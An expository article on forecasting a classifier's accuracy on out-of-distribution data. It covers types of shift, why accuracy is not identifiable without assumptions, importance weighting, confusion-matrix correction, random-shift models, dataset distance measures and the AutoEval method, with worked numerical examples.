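# Predicting a model's accuracy on out-of-distribution data from the features of benchmarks and test sets

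## The forecasting problem: what is known, what is predicted and how a forecast is scored

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a chest X-ray, to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers train it on examples with known answers, called labels, and then measure its accuracy, the share of its answers that are right, on examples held out of the training. The held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training examples, such as the same hospital or website, and from the same years. The score is a sound estimate of how the classifier will do on more data of that kind. But people also use the classifier on other data, where its accuracy is often lower, and they rarely have the labels to measure it. Out-of-distribution performance prediction is the attempt to forecast that accuracy from things people can measure.

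A distribution is how often each combination of input and label occurs. Benchmark data, also called source or in-distribution (ID) data, are labelled and come from the same distribution as the model's training data. New data, also called target or out-of-distribution (OOD) data, come from a different distribution and usually have no labels. Degradation is accuracy on benchmark data minus accuracy on new data. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines it in the same way for medical models, as performance before deployment minus performance after, and proposes a statistical test of whether it exceeds a limit fixed in advance. Since a model's benchmark accuracy is known, a forecast of its accuracy on new data is also a forecast of its degradation.

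Suppose a photograph classifier is tested on a benchmark in which 80% of the images are sharp and 20% are blurred. It gets 95% of the sharp images and 70% of the blurred ones right, so its benchmark accuracy is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90%. The new images are 40% sharp and 60% blurred. If the model does as well as before on each kind of image, its accuracy on the new ones will be 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 70 = 80%, a degradation of 10 points. But the blur may be heavier in the new images than in the benchmark, in which case 70% is too high an estimate for the blurred ones.

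### What can change

A dataset has a distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X and their correct labels Y. This distribution can be factored as P(X)P(Y|X) or as P(Y)P(X|Y), and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

- Covariate shift: the mix of inputs changes, but the correct label for a given input does not. P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays. The usual case is a new hospital. Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024), in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, name scanners from different manufacturers as a common cause.
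- Label shift: the classes become more or less frequent, but the inputs within each class look the same. P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays. A new season can do this. *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) has the example of a model that infers pneumonia from symptoms and works well until the flu season, when cases surge although pneumonia produces the same symptoms as before.
- Concept shift: the relation between inputs and labels changes, so P(Y|X) changes. Here the case is a new labelling rule. After 2020, as Dombrowski and colleagues note, radiologists might label certain patchy opacities in chest X-rays as COVID-19 pneumonia where they had once put bacterial pneumonia. The picture is the same and the right answer is different.
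- Subpopulation shift: the proportions of groups within the data change, or groups appear that were absent from training. The typical worry is a rare group that becomes common. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of datasets with shifts from real applications, show a classifier of land use in satellite images with 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. More African images in the mix would pull the overall figure down even if nothing else changed.

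*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) writes the last of these as a change of weights: the benchmark distribution is a sum of group distributions, Σ αᵢPᵢ(X, Y), and the new distribution is Σ βᵢPᵢ(X, Y), with the same groups in other proportions. The photographs fit this form exactly, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on the benchmark and 0.4 and 0.6 afterwards. (For groups that are wholly absent from training, such as an unseen hospital, Koh and colleagues use a separate name, domain generalization.)

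The four kinds of shift can overlap. The photographs are a case of covariate shift as well as subpopulation shift, as long as a blurred dog is still a dog. Label shift also changes P(Y|X). For example, a cough is more likely to mean pneumonia in flu season than in June. That change can be calculated from the new class frequencies, whereas under concept shift the rule relating inputs to labels is itself different. Dolin and colleagues separate the categories by defining concept shift with P(X) held fixed, but in practice several shifts can happen at once.

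### What the forecaster knows

Sometimes there are no new data yet. A developer choosing a model for next year's patients has only the benchmark, the model's scores on it, and any reasonable guesses about next year. In the photograph example, the forecaster would know the scores of 95% and 70% but would not know that 60% of the coming images will be blurred.

Most of the research assumes a better position, in which the new inputs have arrived without labels. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes a forecaster who has the model, labelled benchmark data that the model did not see in training, and unlabelled new data. An accuracy estimate made from these materials is a label-free estimate. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a diagnostic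 system trained on patients from Beijing and Shanghai that hospitals in Guangzhou are considering. Guangzhou has plenty of scans, but they have no diagnoses yet. In the same position, the forecaster with the photographs can count the blurred ones and arrive at 80%, but cannot check whether the model still gets 70% of them right.

Checking a forecast requires labels, but even a few help. Someone who labels a hundred of the new blurred images can see whether a forecast of 70% accuracy is roughly correct. But labels are expensive and slow to get, and Dolin and colleagues point out that in medicine the true labels often come late or never. The survey by Yu and colleagues also sorts evaluation methods by the test data available, but its labelled category assumes a fully labelled test set, so accuracy can be measured directly and doesn't need to be forecast.

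The main dispute in this field is how well a forecaster can predict accuracy from the middle position. Garg and colleagues proved that no label-free method works for every kind of shift. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) still calls the task "highly challenging", and attributes part of the difficulty to methods that rely only on the model under test, whose predictions become biased when the data shift.

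### What the forecast is about

A clinic that accepts only models above some minimum accuracy needs an estimate of the level, meaning the model's percentage accuracy on the clinic's own patients. This is the hardest target to predict.

A team choosing the best of ten models for one set of unlabelled images only needs to rank the models, not predict the exact accuracy of each. Someone with one model and several places to use it needs to rank the datasets instead, to see where the model will do well and where a person should check its work. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate tasks, "model-centric" and "dataset-centric" evaluation, and tests the same quantities on both.

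Models can be ranked correctly even when the estimates of their accuracy are badly wrong. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) distinguishes benchmarking, which compares models, from evaluation, which concerns absolute performance on the data of interest. As evidence, Talwar cites earlier work on image models, whose accuracy was noticeably lower on freshly collected images than on the established benchmark, although their ranking hardly changed. Talwar focuses on test data that a model may have seen during training, but the same distinction applies to shifted data.

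Many forecasting methods predict only a ranking. They produce a surrogate score, a number that should rise with accuracy, rather than a percentage. Converting this score to a percentage normally requires a regression fitted to other shifted datasets that have labels, and a forecaster may not have any. Ranking by degradation, the drop in accuracy under shift, can also differ from ranking by accuracy. When one model is tested on several datasets, the dataset with the lowest accuracy also has the largest degradation. When several models are compared, the model that degrades more may still be the better choice: a model that drops from 95% to 80% degrades more than one that drops from 85% to 78%, but it is still more accurate after the shift.

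OOD detection is one of two other research problems that use many of the same methods. It looks for single unusual inputs, typically from classes the model was not trained on, so that the model can decline to answer. Dombrowski and colleagues observe that an outlier leads people to distrust the model's answer on that one input, while drift in the data as a whole leads them to retrain the model or stop using it. In the photograph example, one benchmark image in five was blurred, so no blurred image is unusual by itself. A perfect detector could therefore flag nothing while accuracy fell by 10 points.

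The other related field is robustness research, which tries to build models that lose less accuracy on out-of-distribution data. Forecasting leaves the model unchanged, so a forecast of 60% is successful if the model then scores 60%, even if that is too low for the model to be useful.

### How to score a forecast

The natural measure for forecasts of accuracy levels is the mean absolute error (MAE), the absolute difference between forecast and true accuracy, averaged over the new datasets. If the forecasts are 80% and 70% and the true values are 76% and 75%, the differences are 4 and 5 points and the MAE is 4.5 points. Garg and colleagues compare methods by MAE and use the labels of the new data only to calculate the true accuracy.

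An MAE is hard to interpret without a baseline to compare it with. The simplest baseline is to predict that accuracy will not change. For the photographs, that prediction is 90%, which is off by 10 points if the true figure is 80%. Where accuracy falls on every dataset, the baseline's MAE equals the average drop. An MAE of 3 points is therefore much better than the baseline where models lose 30 points on average, but no better where they lose 3.

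Surrogate scores are not in per cent, so they need a measure of association. One is R², the coefficient of determination. Plot the score against true accuracy, with one point for each model or dataset, and draw the best straight line; R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that the line accounts for, from 0 to 1. The other common choice is Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order:

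ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models or datasets, and dᵢ is the difference between the rank of item i by score and its rank by true accuracy. ρ runs from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (correct order). If a forecast swaps two neighbours in a ranking of five models and ranks the rest correctly, Σ dᵢ² is 2 and ρ is 0.9.

R² and ρ can disagree badly. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a large test of forecasting methods, plots one score against accuracy for many models on real-world photographs from OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects in four visual styles. R² is 0.912 but ρ is only 0.475, because a handful of outlier models have accuracy below 40%. A line that runs from a dense cluster to a few distant points will fit well even when the score ranks the models inside the cluster poorly, and those are the models that anybody would want to choose between. On paintings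 from another dataset, PACS, a different score has an R² of 0.881 and a ρ of −0.911, because the score falls as accuracy rises and R² takes no account of direction. In a third case, accuracy mostly rises with the score, but along a curve, so R² is only 0.475 while ρ is 0.793.

*ODP-Bench* uses ρ as its main measure, which is reasonable for a test of ordering. But ρ doesn't detect a constant error: a forecast that is 15 points too high for every model has a ρ of 1, an R² of 1 and an MAE of 15. Rank correlation also gives mistakes among poor models the same weight as mistakes among good ones. *ODP-Bench* therefore also calculates ρ over only the models that a method ranked highest. On part of NICO++, a set of photographs with varied backgrounds, one method had a ρ of 0.952 over all models but only 0.455 among the ten it ranked highest. On ImageNet-A, a set of images chosen because a strong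 model had misclassified them, another method ordered the whole pool poorly but had a ρ of 0.927 within its top tenth.

The score also depends on which models are in the pool. Some earlier papers computed R² and ρ only among models with the same architecture, and most of their values were above 0.95. A pool of mixed architectures is a harder test and closer to the choice users face.

Some forecasts concern single questions instead of whole datasets. The forecaster, which may itself be a trained model (an assessor), gives a probability that a certain model will answer a certain question correctly. Two further measures for these forecasts are AUROC and expected calibration error (ECE). AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model gets right has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one it gets wrong, with ties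 counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. ECE measures how closely the forecast probabilities match the share of questions the model gets right. It groups questions into bins by forecast probability and averages the gap between each bin's average forecast and its share of right answers, weighting each bin by its number of questions.

A forecast can score perfectly on one of these measures and fail on the other. If a forecaster assigns 0.90 to every benchmark photograph, the ECE is zero because the model gets 90% right, but the AUROC is 0.5 because photographs the model gets right receive the same forecast as those it gets wrong. Assigning 0.95 to sharp images and 0.70 to blurred ones keeps the ECE at zero and raises the AUROC to about 0.72. If the model still gets 95% of sharp images and 70% of blurred ones right on the new images, the forecast by image type keeps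 its ECE of zero, while the flat 0.90 forecast now has an ECE of 0.10.

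## Why no forecast works without an assumption about the change

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would fit only one value of it. A coin's bias is identifiable because, although ten tosses give only a rough estimate, enough tosses would give one as precise as we like. Accuracy on new data may not be identifiable, because even unlimited benchmark data and unlimited unlabelled inputs can fit several values equally well.

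In the photograph example, the forecast of 80% assumes that the model still gets 70% of the blurred images right. Suppose the people who label the new images follow a different rule for blurred ones, and the model's answers match that rule only half the time. Accuracy is then 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 50 = 68%. The new images are identical in both cases, so no calculation on them can determine whether accuracy is 80% or 68%. Another million unlabelled images would only make the estimated share of blurred ones more precise.

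### The general argument

Garg and colleagues proved that the problem is general. Accuracy on the new data is an average, over the new inputs, of the probability that the model's answer is the correct label:

accuracy = Σₓ P_new(X = x) · P_new(Y = f(x) | X = x)

Here f(x) is the class that the model assigns to input x. The formula depends on both P(X) and P(Y|X) for the new data. Unlabelled inputs give only P(X). The benchmark's labels come from the old distribution, so they don't constrain P(Y|X) in the new data unless the forecaster assumes some link between the two distributions. The accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is therefore identifiable only if an assumption determines P(Y|X) for the new data.

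By Proposition 1 of the paper, when f may be any classifier, its accuracy on the new data is identifiable if and only if the benchmark distribution and the new inputs leave only one possible P(Y|X). If only one is possible, the formula above gives the accuracy. For the converse, suppose there are two classes, 0 and 1, and two candidates for P(Y|X) remain. Consider a classifier that predicts 0 wherever the first candidate gives class 1 a higher probability than the second does, and 1 wherever it gives class 1 a lower probability. On every input where the candidates differ, this classifier is more likely to be wrong under the first. Its error rate therefore depends on which candidate is true, but everything the forecaster can observe is the same under both.

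The proof uses a classifier built for the purpose. For some other classifier, the two candidates might give the same accuracy because gains on some inputs cancel losses on others, but a forecaster has no way of knowing whether they do. Garg and colleagues point out that the proposition also makes estimating a model's accuracy as hard, in general, as finding the best possible classifier. Anyone who knows P(Y|X) for the new data can build that classifier by choosing the most probable label for each input.

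Their Corollary 1, that no single method works under every kind of shift, follows directly, and they illustrate it with two bell curves. Each input is a single number, and the inputs of each class follow a normal distribution with the same width but a different mean. On the benchmark, class 0 makes up a share α of the data. The new inputs are a mixture of the same two curves, with a share β in place of α. The same unlabelled data could result from label shift, if class 0 had become rarer or more common, or from covariate shift, if inputs near one of the means had become more common while each input kept its old probability of belonging to class 0.

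To put numbers on it, let the means be −1 and 1 and the standard deviation 1, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.4, and take the best possible classifier for the benchmark. Its benchmark accuracy is 88.8%. On the new data its accuracy is 83.6% under covariate shift and 75.4% under label shift. The difference is easiest to see at an input of 0, halfway between the means, where the two curves are equally high and the classifier answers "class 0". Under covariate shift that answer is right 80% of the time, as before. Under label shift it is right 40% of the time. (The paper states that the two error rates differ for every classifier, which is slightly too strong. They coincide if the benchmark classes are equally common and the classifier draws its line halfway between the means. One case of disagreement is enough for the corollary.)

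### The price of assuming nothing

A forecaster who assumes nothing about the blurred photographs can still give a range. If the model gets 95% of the sharp ones right and anywhere from none to all of the blurred ones, its accuracy is between 38% and 98%. Statisticians call this partial identification, meaning that the data can narrow the answer to a set of values but no further. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) treats a model's worst-case error this way, as a set of possibilities that all fit the training data.

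A range like that is safe but nearly useless, and a recent theorem shows that this trade-off is hard to avoid. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that return a short list of plausible labels when no single label is clear. The lists should include the true label for a set share of each class, such as 90%. Returning every label would achieve this, but the lists would carry no information. The paper constructs two new distributions with the same unlabelled inputs. A certain class occurs equally under both in one region of the input space, but under only one of them in a second region, where the classifier scores that class as implausible. If a label-free method adds the class to its lists in the second region, they are needlessly long under one distribution, and if it leaves the class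 out, they miss true members under the other. Choosing at random or collecting more unlabelled inputs doesn't solve the problem.

The theorem applies when the shift is unrestricted. Han and colleagues stress that it does not rule out label-free guarantees under covariate shift, label shift or any other assumption that relates the new distribution to the old one.

### Importance weighting under covariate shift

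Under covariate shift P(Y|X) stays the same, so the forecaster already has it from the benchmark. The error rate on new data is a sum over inputs and labels, which can be rewritten as a sum over the benchmark distribution:

error = Σ P_new(x, y) · 1[f(x) ≠ y] = Σ P_bench(x, y) · w(x) · 1[f(x) ≠ y]

The bracket is 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right. Because P(Y|X) is unchanged, it cancels out of the weight P_new(x, y) / P_bench(x, y), which leaves w(x) = P_new(x) / P_bench(x). Computing this ratio requires no labels. This method, called importance weighting, weights each benchmark example by how common such inputs are in the new data relative to the benchmark.

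Sharp photographs fall from 80% of the benchmark to 40% of the new data, so each gets a weight of 0.5. Blurred ones rise from 20% to 60%, so each gets a weight of 3. Out of 100 benchmark photographs, the model gets 76 of the 80 sharp ones and 14 of the 20 blurred ones right. The weighted count of right answers is 76 × 0.5 + 14 × 3 = 80, out of a total weight of 80 × 0.5 + 20 × 3 = 100, so the estimated accuracy on the new data is 80%.

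The ratio is hard to estimate for real inputs such as whole images or patient records, which don't come sorted into two bins. A common way is to train a second classifier to tell new inputs from benchmark inputs and convert its probabilities into weights. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes another way, which is to estimate weights only for slices of the data that matter to the model's errors. Sharp and blurred inputs are examples of such slices.

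Even correct weights add noise. Each blurred photograph in the sample of 100 counts three times, so one extra mistake on a blurred photograph lowers the estimated accuracy by 3 points. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², the 100 weighted photographs give an estimate only as precise as 50 unweighted ones would. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) reduces this noise by choosing the reweighting closest to the benchmark distribution among all those that match selected averages of the new inputs. Its error estimates were 30 to 70% better than those of earlier methods. But choosing the closest reweighting assumes that the data changed no more than those averages require.

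Sometimes the benchmark is also missing some labels. For example, a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) shows that a forecaster can still estimate the error on new data if it also assumes that cases with the same features are labeled at random and that every kind of case has some chance of being labeled.

### The confusion-matrix correction under label shift

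Under label shift, the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so the model gives each answer to members of a class as often as it did on the benchmark, where the forecaster can measure those rates. To predict accuracy, the forecaster also needs the new class frequencies, and can work them out from those rates and the model's answers on the new data.

Suppose a model flags 70% of patients who have pneumonia and 10% of those who don't. On a benchmark where 10% of patients have it, the model flags 16% of them and is right 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 90 = 88% of the time. In flu season it flags 28%. If π is the new share of patients with pneumonia, then

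0.7π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.28

so π = 0.3. Accuracy is now 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 90 = 84%, a degradation of 4 points, and nobody had to diagnose a single new patient.

With more classes, the same calculation uses a confusion matrix C, whose entry Cᵢⱼ is the rate at which the model answers i when the truth is j. If q lists the shares of the model's answers on the new data and π lists the true class shares, then q = Cπ, so π = C⁻¹q, and accuracy is Σⱼ πⱼCⱼⱼ. This requires C to be invertible. With two classes, that means the model must flag sick and healthy people at different rates, because otherwise the share it flags would be the same however many people are sick. The new data must also contain no class absent from the benchmark.

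In *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023) contrast the matrix method with likelihood methods, which search for the class frequencies that best explain the model's predicted probabilities on the new inputs. Likelihood methods assume that those probabilities are accurate, which they often aren't in modern neural networks, while the matrix method tolerates inaccurate ones. When they compared four ways of estimating the class weights on a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, a regularised version of the matrix method gave the best results. Their final estimates improved further when they used the true weights, so some of the remaining error came from estimating the weights.

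Two extensions relax the assumption a little. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) applies the two-class calculation separately within each group of people, so a disease may become more common among the old and rarer among the young. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) lets the distribution of inputs within each class change, as long as the change multiplies every class's distribution by the same function of x. The new class frequencies are still identifiable if every class occurs in the new data and no class's input distribution is a weighted sum of the others.

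None of these estimators indicates when its assumption is false. If the change in the example of the two bell curves is label shift, importance weighting predicts an accuracy of 83.6%, but the model scores 75.4%. On the relabelled photographs, the same method predicts 80% instead of 68%.

### Inputs unlike anything in the benchmark

Importance weighting also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of input in the new data must occur in the benchmark. Suppose a tenth of the new images are night photographs, the rest are the sharp and blurred ones, and the benchmark has no night photographs. Computing their weight would mean dividing by zero. If the model gets 80% of the other images right, its overall accuracy could be anything from 72% to 82%, depending on the night ones. Assuming that P(Y|X) stays the same doesn't help, because the benchmark has no P(Y|X) for night photographs. The classical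 error bounds add a measure of shift to the benchmark error. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that without overlap, the part of this shift that concerns P(Y|X) is not well defined, so nobody can estimate the bounds.

Whether a system can guarantee its accuracy depends on the share of unfamiliar inputs, which a larger sample doesn't reduce. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) calculates how large that share can be for a system that may decline some inputs but has to answer a minimum fraction of them with few errors. Suppose a system must answer 80% of inputs with at most 5% of its answers wrong, and it makes no mistakes on familiar inputs. It can meet the target as long as unfamiliar inputs make up no more than 24% of the data. At exactly 24%, out of every 100 inputs, it answers the 76 familiar ones and 4 unfamiliar ones. Even if it gets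 all 4 of those wrong, only 5% of its 80 answers are errors. Above 24%, no procedure can guarantee the target, whatever the sample size.

Inputs that look new may still resemble the old ones in the features that matter for the label. If brightness is irrelevant to a photograph's label, a forecaster can adjust the night images to daylight brightness before computing the importance weights. Garg and colleagues note that importance weighting remains valid after any transformation that keeps all the information about the label, provided that P(Y|X) is unchanged and the transformed old and new data overlap. It is hard to know which transformation has these properties.

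Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, work out when data are enough to answer that question. They want to build an accurate classifier for the new data rather than forecast the accuracy of an existing one, but the difficulty is the same. In their example, the inputs are points in a plane, and the learner knows that one coordinate is enough to determine the label in both the old and the new data, but not which one. If only one coordinate predicts the benchmark labels, the learner can identify it from those labels. If both do, but the new points lie close to the old ones along only one of them, the unlabelled inputs are enough to choose between them. If both coordinates fit all the available data but imply different labels for the new points, somebody has to label a few of those points.

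### Do real shifts behave this badly?

A practitioner may find all this irrelevant, because nobody chooses the true labels to make a particular model fail, and nobody deploys the specially constructed classifier from the proof of Proposition 1. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) similarly observe that the correct labelling of the new data is fixed and does not depend on the model. They add that an assumption only has to hold for the classifiers people want to assess, such as those that ordinary training produces, which are a tiny fraction of all possible classifiers. They also argue from simplicity that if the model would do well on the new data under every reasonably simple labelling rule that roughly agrees with the benchmark labels, it is more likely that the model does well than that the true rule is very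 complicated.

This is a good reason to think that forecasting can work in practice, but it doesn't remove the need for an assumption. Rosenfeld and Garg themselves write that bounding error under shift is "fundamentally impossible without assumptions". A method that succeeded in past tests did so because some condition held in those tests, and anyone who uses it again assumes the condition will hold again, whether or not they can state it. This applies to Average Thresholded Confidence, which Garg and colleagues proposed in the same paper as their impossibility result. In a footnote, Rosenfeld and Garg trace the question of when to trust a black box with a good record back to Hume.

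The practitioner's objection is also weaker against the example of the two bell curves than against the proof. The example uses the best available classifier for the benchmark and the two most ordinary shifts in the literature, covariate shift and label shift. A forecaster who assumes the wrong one of these shifts still gets the accuracy wrong by 8 points.

### Assuming that the change is random

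Covariate shift and label shift each hold one factor of the distribution fixed. *Calibrated inference* (Jeong and Rothenhäusler, 2022) introduced a model in which nothing has to stay fixed, but the change has no preferred direction. The model divides the space of all input-label pairs into many small cells of equal probability, multiplies each cell's probability by an independently drawn random positive number, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Since the cells contain labels as well as inputs, P(X) and P(Y|X) both change.

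The useful consequence is that one number describes the size of the whole change. Let g be any function of an input and its label. The difference between its average in the benchmark sample and its average in a sample of new data is then roughly normal, with mean zero and variance

(1/n_bench + 1/n_new + δ²) · Var(g)

where the n's are sample sizes and δ measures the strength of the shift. Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, explain why this helps a forecaster without labels: δ is the same for every g, so one can estimate it from functions of the inputs alone and then apply it to functions that involve the label.

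The correctness of a model's answer is one such function. Suppose the samples are large, and the average brightness, contrast and other features of the new photographs have each moved by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Then δ is about 0.1. For a model with 90% accuracy, correctness has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, so accuracy on the new data should be within about 6 points of 90% (1.96 × 0.1 × 0.3 ≈ 0.06) in 95 cases out of 100. Because this interval is still centred on 90%, the shift model gives a margin of error but predicts no average drop in accuracy. This is a real limitation, since accuracy tends to fall under shift.

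The uncertainty is also larger for small groups. Under a formula in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (Jeong and Rothenhäusler, 2024), the same δ of 0.1 gives the change in accuracy a standard deviation of about 2.4 points on the sharp photographs and about 10 points on the blurred ones, which make up a fifth of the benchmark.

In the running example, though, the share of blurred photographs rises from 20% to 60%, a full standard deviation. If everything else has moved by a tenth of a standard deviation, the change in blur is not random. For such cases, Jin and Rothenhäusler use a hybrid method that reweights for the features that changed systematically and treats the remaining change as random. For the photographs, this gives a predicted accuracy of about 80%, plus or minus 7 or 8 points. On three collections of data from multiple sites, the hybrid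 estimates had smaller errors than estimates that assumed covariate shift alone.

The best evidence for random shifts comes from psychology. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed 680 studies in which 65 sites repeated the same experiments, and tried to predict the result at one site from the result at another. Even after they adjusted for participants' age, gender, education and similar traits, their 95% prediction intervals contained the true result less than 95% of the time, and sometimes less often than intervals that ignored the shift. But after standardisation, the change in outcomes for people with the same traits was usually no larger than the change in the traits themselves, as the random-shift model predicts. Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, found a similar pattern in five years of sales records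 from ten stores, where the differences between stores looked like sampling noise but were larger.

These are treatment effects and sales figures, not classifier accuracy, and the psychologists were all trying to follow the same protocol. Jin and colleagues warn that the random model may not suit a case where one study recruits university students and another only middle-aged people. A forecaster can test the random model on inputs by checking whether their averages have all moved by similar amounts, but cannot test it on labels that don't exist yet. A new labelling rule for blurred photographs would not change any of those averages. The forecaster would correct for the blur, estimate δ at close to zero, and report 80% with a very narrow margin for a classifier that scores 68%.

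## Distance between datasets

Unlabelled inputs show how far the inputs have shifted, but not whether the labelling rule has changed. Much of the early work on label-free estimates tried to predict accuracy from the size of this shift. This approach assumes that accuracy falls as data move away from the training data, that a distance between datasets measures the shift, and that the relation between distance and accuracy is stable from one shift to the next. If all three assumptions hold, a forecaster can learn the relation on shifts with labels, compute the distance to the new data and use it to predict accuracy.

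### Four distances

One way to compare two datasets is to train a second classifier to tell them apart. If it does no better than guessing, the datasets are alike. Elsahar and Gallé (2019), in *To Annotate or Not?*, compute the proxy A-distance (PAD) from this classifier's error rate e:

PAD = 1 − 2e

PAD is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance and 1 if it makes no errors. Suppose that the datasets in the photograph example differ only in their share of blurred images, which is 20% in the benchmark and 60% in the new dataset. The best classifier then labels every blurred photograph as new and every sharp one as benchmark. With equal numbers from both datasets, it is wrong about 20% of the benchmark photographs and 40% of the new ones, so the error rate e is 0.3 and PAD is 0.4.

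PAD is a "proxy" because it stands in for a quantity that nobody can usually compute, the H-divergence:

2 · sup |P_bench(h(x) = 1) − P_new(h(x) = 1)|

The supremum (the largest value) is over all two-way classifiers h in some class H. Finding the best h is intractable, so people train one and use its error rate. For the photographs the H-divergence is 2 × |0.2 − 0.6| = 0.8, twice the PAD. (Some papers include the factor of 2 in PAD as well.)

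Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs no second classifier. It uses a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two inputs are:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(x, z)]

Here x and x′ are random benchmark inputs, and z and z′ are random new ones. MMD is zero if inputs are as similar across the two datasets as they are within them. If each photograph is represented only by a 1 for blurred or a 0 for sharp, and k multiplies the two values, MMD is the difference between the datasets' shares of blurred photographs, which is 0.4.

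The Fréchet distance compares means and covariances of features. The features are usually the activations of a neural network's last layer before its output, which turn each image into a list of numbers. With mean vectors μ and covariance matrices Σ,

FD = ‖μ_bench − μ_new‖² + Tr(Σ_bench + Σ_new − 2(Σ_bench Σ_new)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a single feature, this is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. With blur as the only feature, it comes to 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17. A change that leaves all means and covariances as they were has a Fréchet distance of zero, however large it is in other respects.

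For tables of frequencies, such as word counts, the usual choice is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), in *dashi*, a software library for studying shift in health data, define it as

JSD(P‖Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = ½(P + Q)

KL(P‖M) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ P log(P/M). With base-2 logarithms, the result runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The photographs have a divergence of 0.12. Its square root, 0.35, is a distance in the strict mathematical sense.

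The shift between datasets is easy to measure, but the result depends on the features used. Elsahar and Gallé give the example of a program that finds names in newsgroup posts. The "To:" line easily distinguishes one group's posts from another's but has almost nothing to do with finding names. They therefore also compute PAD from the hidden features of the model under test, on the theory that a trained model has discarded most of what is irrelevant to its task.

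### What a distance can guarantee

The theoretical support for the first premise is a theorem about two-class problems that Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2010. For every classifier h in a class H,

error_new(h) ≤ error_bench(h) + ½ d + λ

The term d is related to the H-divergence. Any two classifiers in H disagree at some rate on the benchmark and at some rate on the new data, and d is twice the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of classifiers. It can be estimated without labels. The term λ, the best joint error, is the lowest sum of benchmark error and new-data error that any single classifier in H can reach.

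To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier whose errors on the benchmark and the new data add up to λ. On the new data, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of d, they disagree on the new data at a rate at most ½ d higher than on the benchmark. On the benchmark, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most the sum of their benchmark errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

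Nobody can compute λ without labels for the new data. Suppose H contains classifiers that disagree on exactly the blurred photographs. Then ½ d is 0.4, and by the bound the error is at most 10% + 40% + λ. The 0.4 is the same whether the labellers keep their old rule for blurred photographs or adopt a new one, so only λ can change with the rule. People who use the bound generally assume that λ is small, meaning that some classifier would do well on both datasets. That is often reasonable, but it is an assumption about P(Y|X), and any forecast made without labels for the new data needs one.

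The bound also rules out a large fall in accuracy only when d and λ are both small. If d is large, accuracy may fall a long way, stay the same or rise. Even with λ at zero, the theorem guarantees only 50% accuracy on the photographs, while the forecast from the two image types was 80%.

### Fitting a line

Predicting accuracy from distance requires first fitting the relationship between the two on shifts where labels exist. Elsahar and Gallé used labelled datasets from other domains for this. They trained a model to classify reviews as positive or negative in each of 23 domains (21 Amazon product categories, Yelp and IMDB) and tested each model on the other 22, which gave 506 shifts. For each shift, they fitted a straight line between distance and accuracy drop on the remaining labelled datasets, then used it to predict the drop on the dataset left out.

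Predictions using PAD computed on the model's hidden features had a mean absolute error of 2.15 points, compared with 5.2 points for a baseline that always predicted the average drop on the other datasets. On part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, the error was 0.88 points with PAD and 1.06 points with the baseline, so PAD reduced it by less than a fifth of a point. The slope also varied with the domain on which the model was trained. This is a problem for the third premise, because a line fitted for one model may not suit another.

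Few forecasters have a shelf of labelled datasets from other domains. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, found a way to manufacture them, which they named AutoEval:

1. Take a labelled "seed" set from the same distribution as the training data.
2. Make many altered copies of it. For each copy, Deng and Zheng replaced the background of the images with a random patch from an unrelated photograph, then applied three of six transformations, such as rotation or a change in brightness. The object stays in the picture, so its label stays correct.
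3. Run the classifier on each copy, and record its accuracy and the statistics of its features.
4. Fit a regression that predicts accuracy from the statistics.
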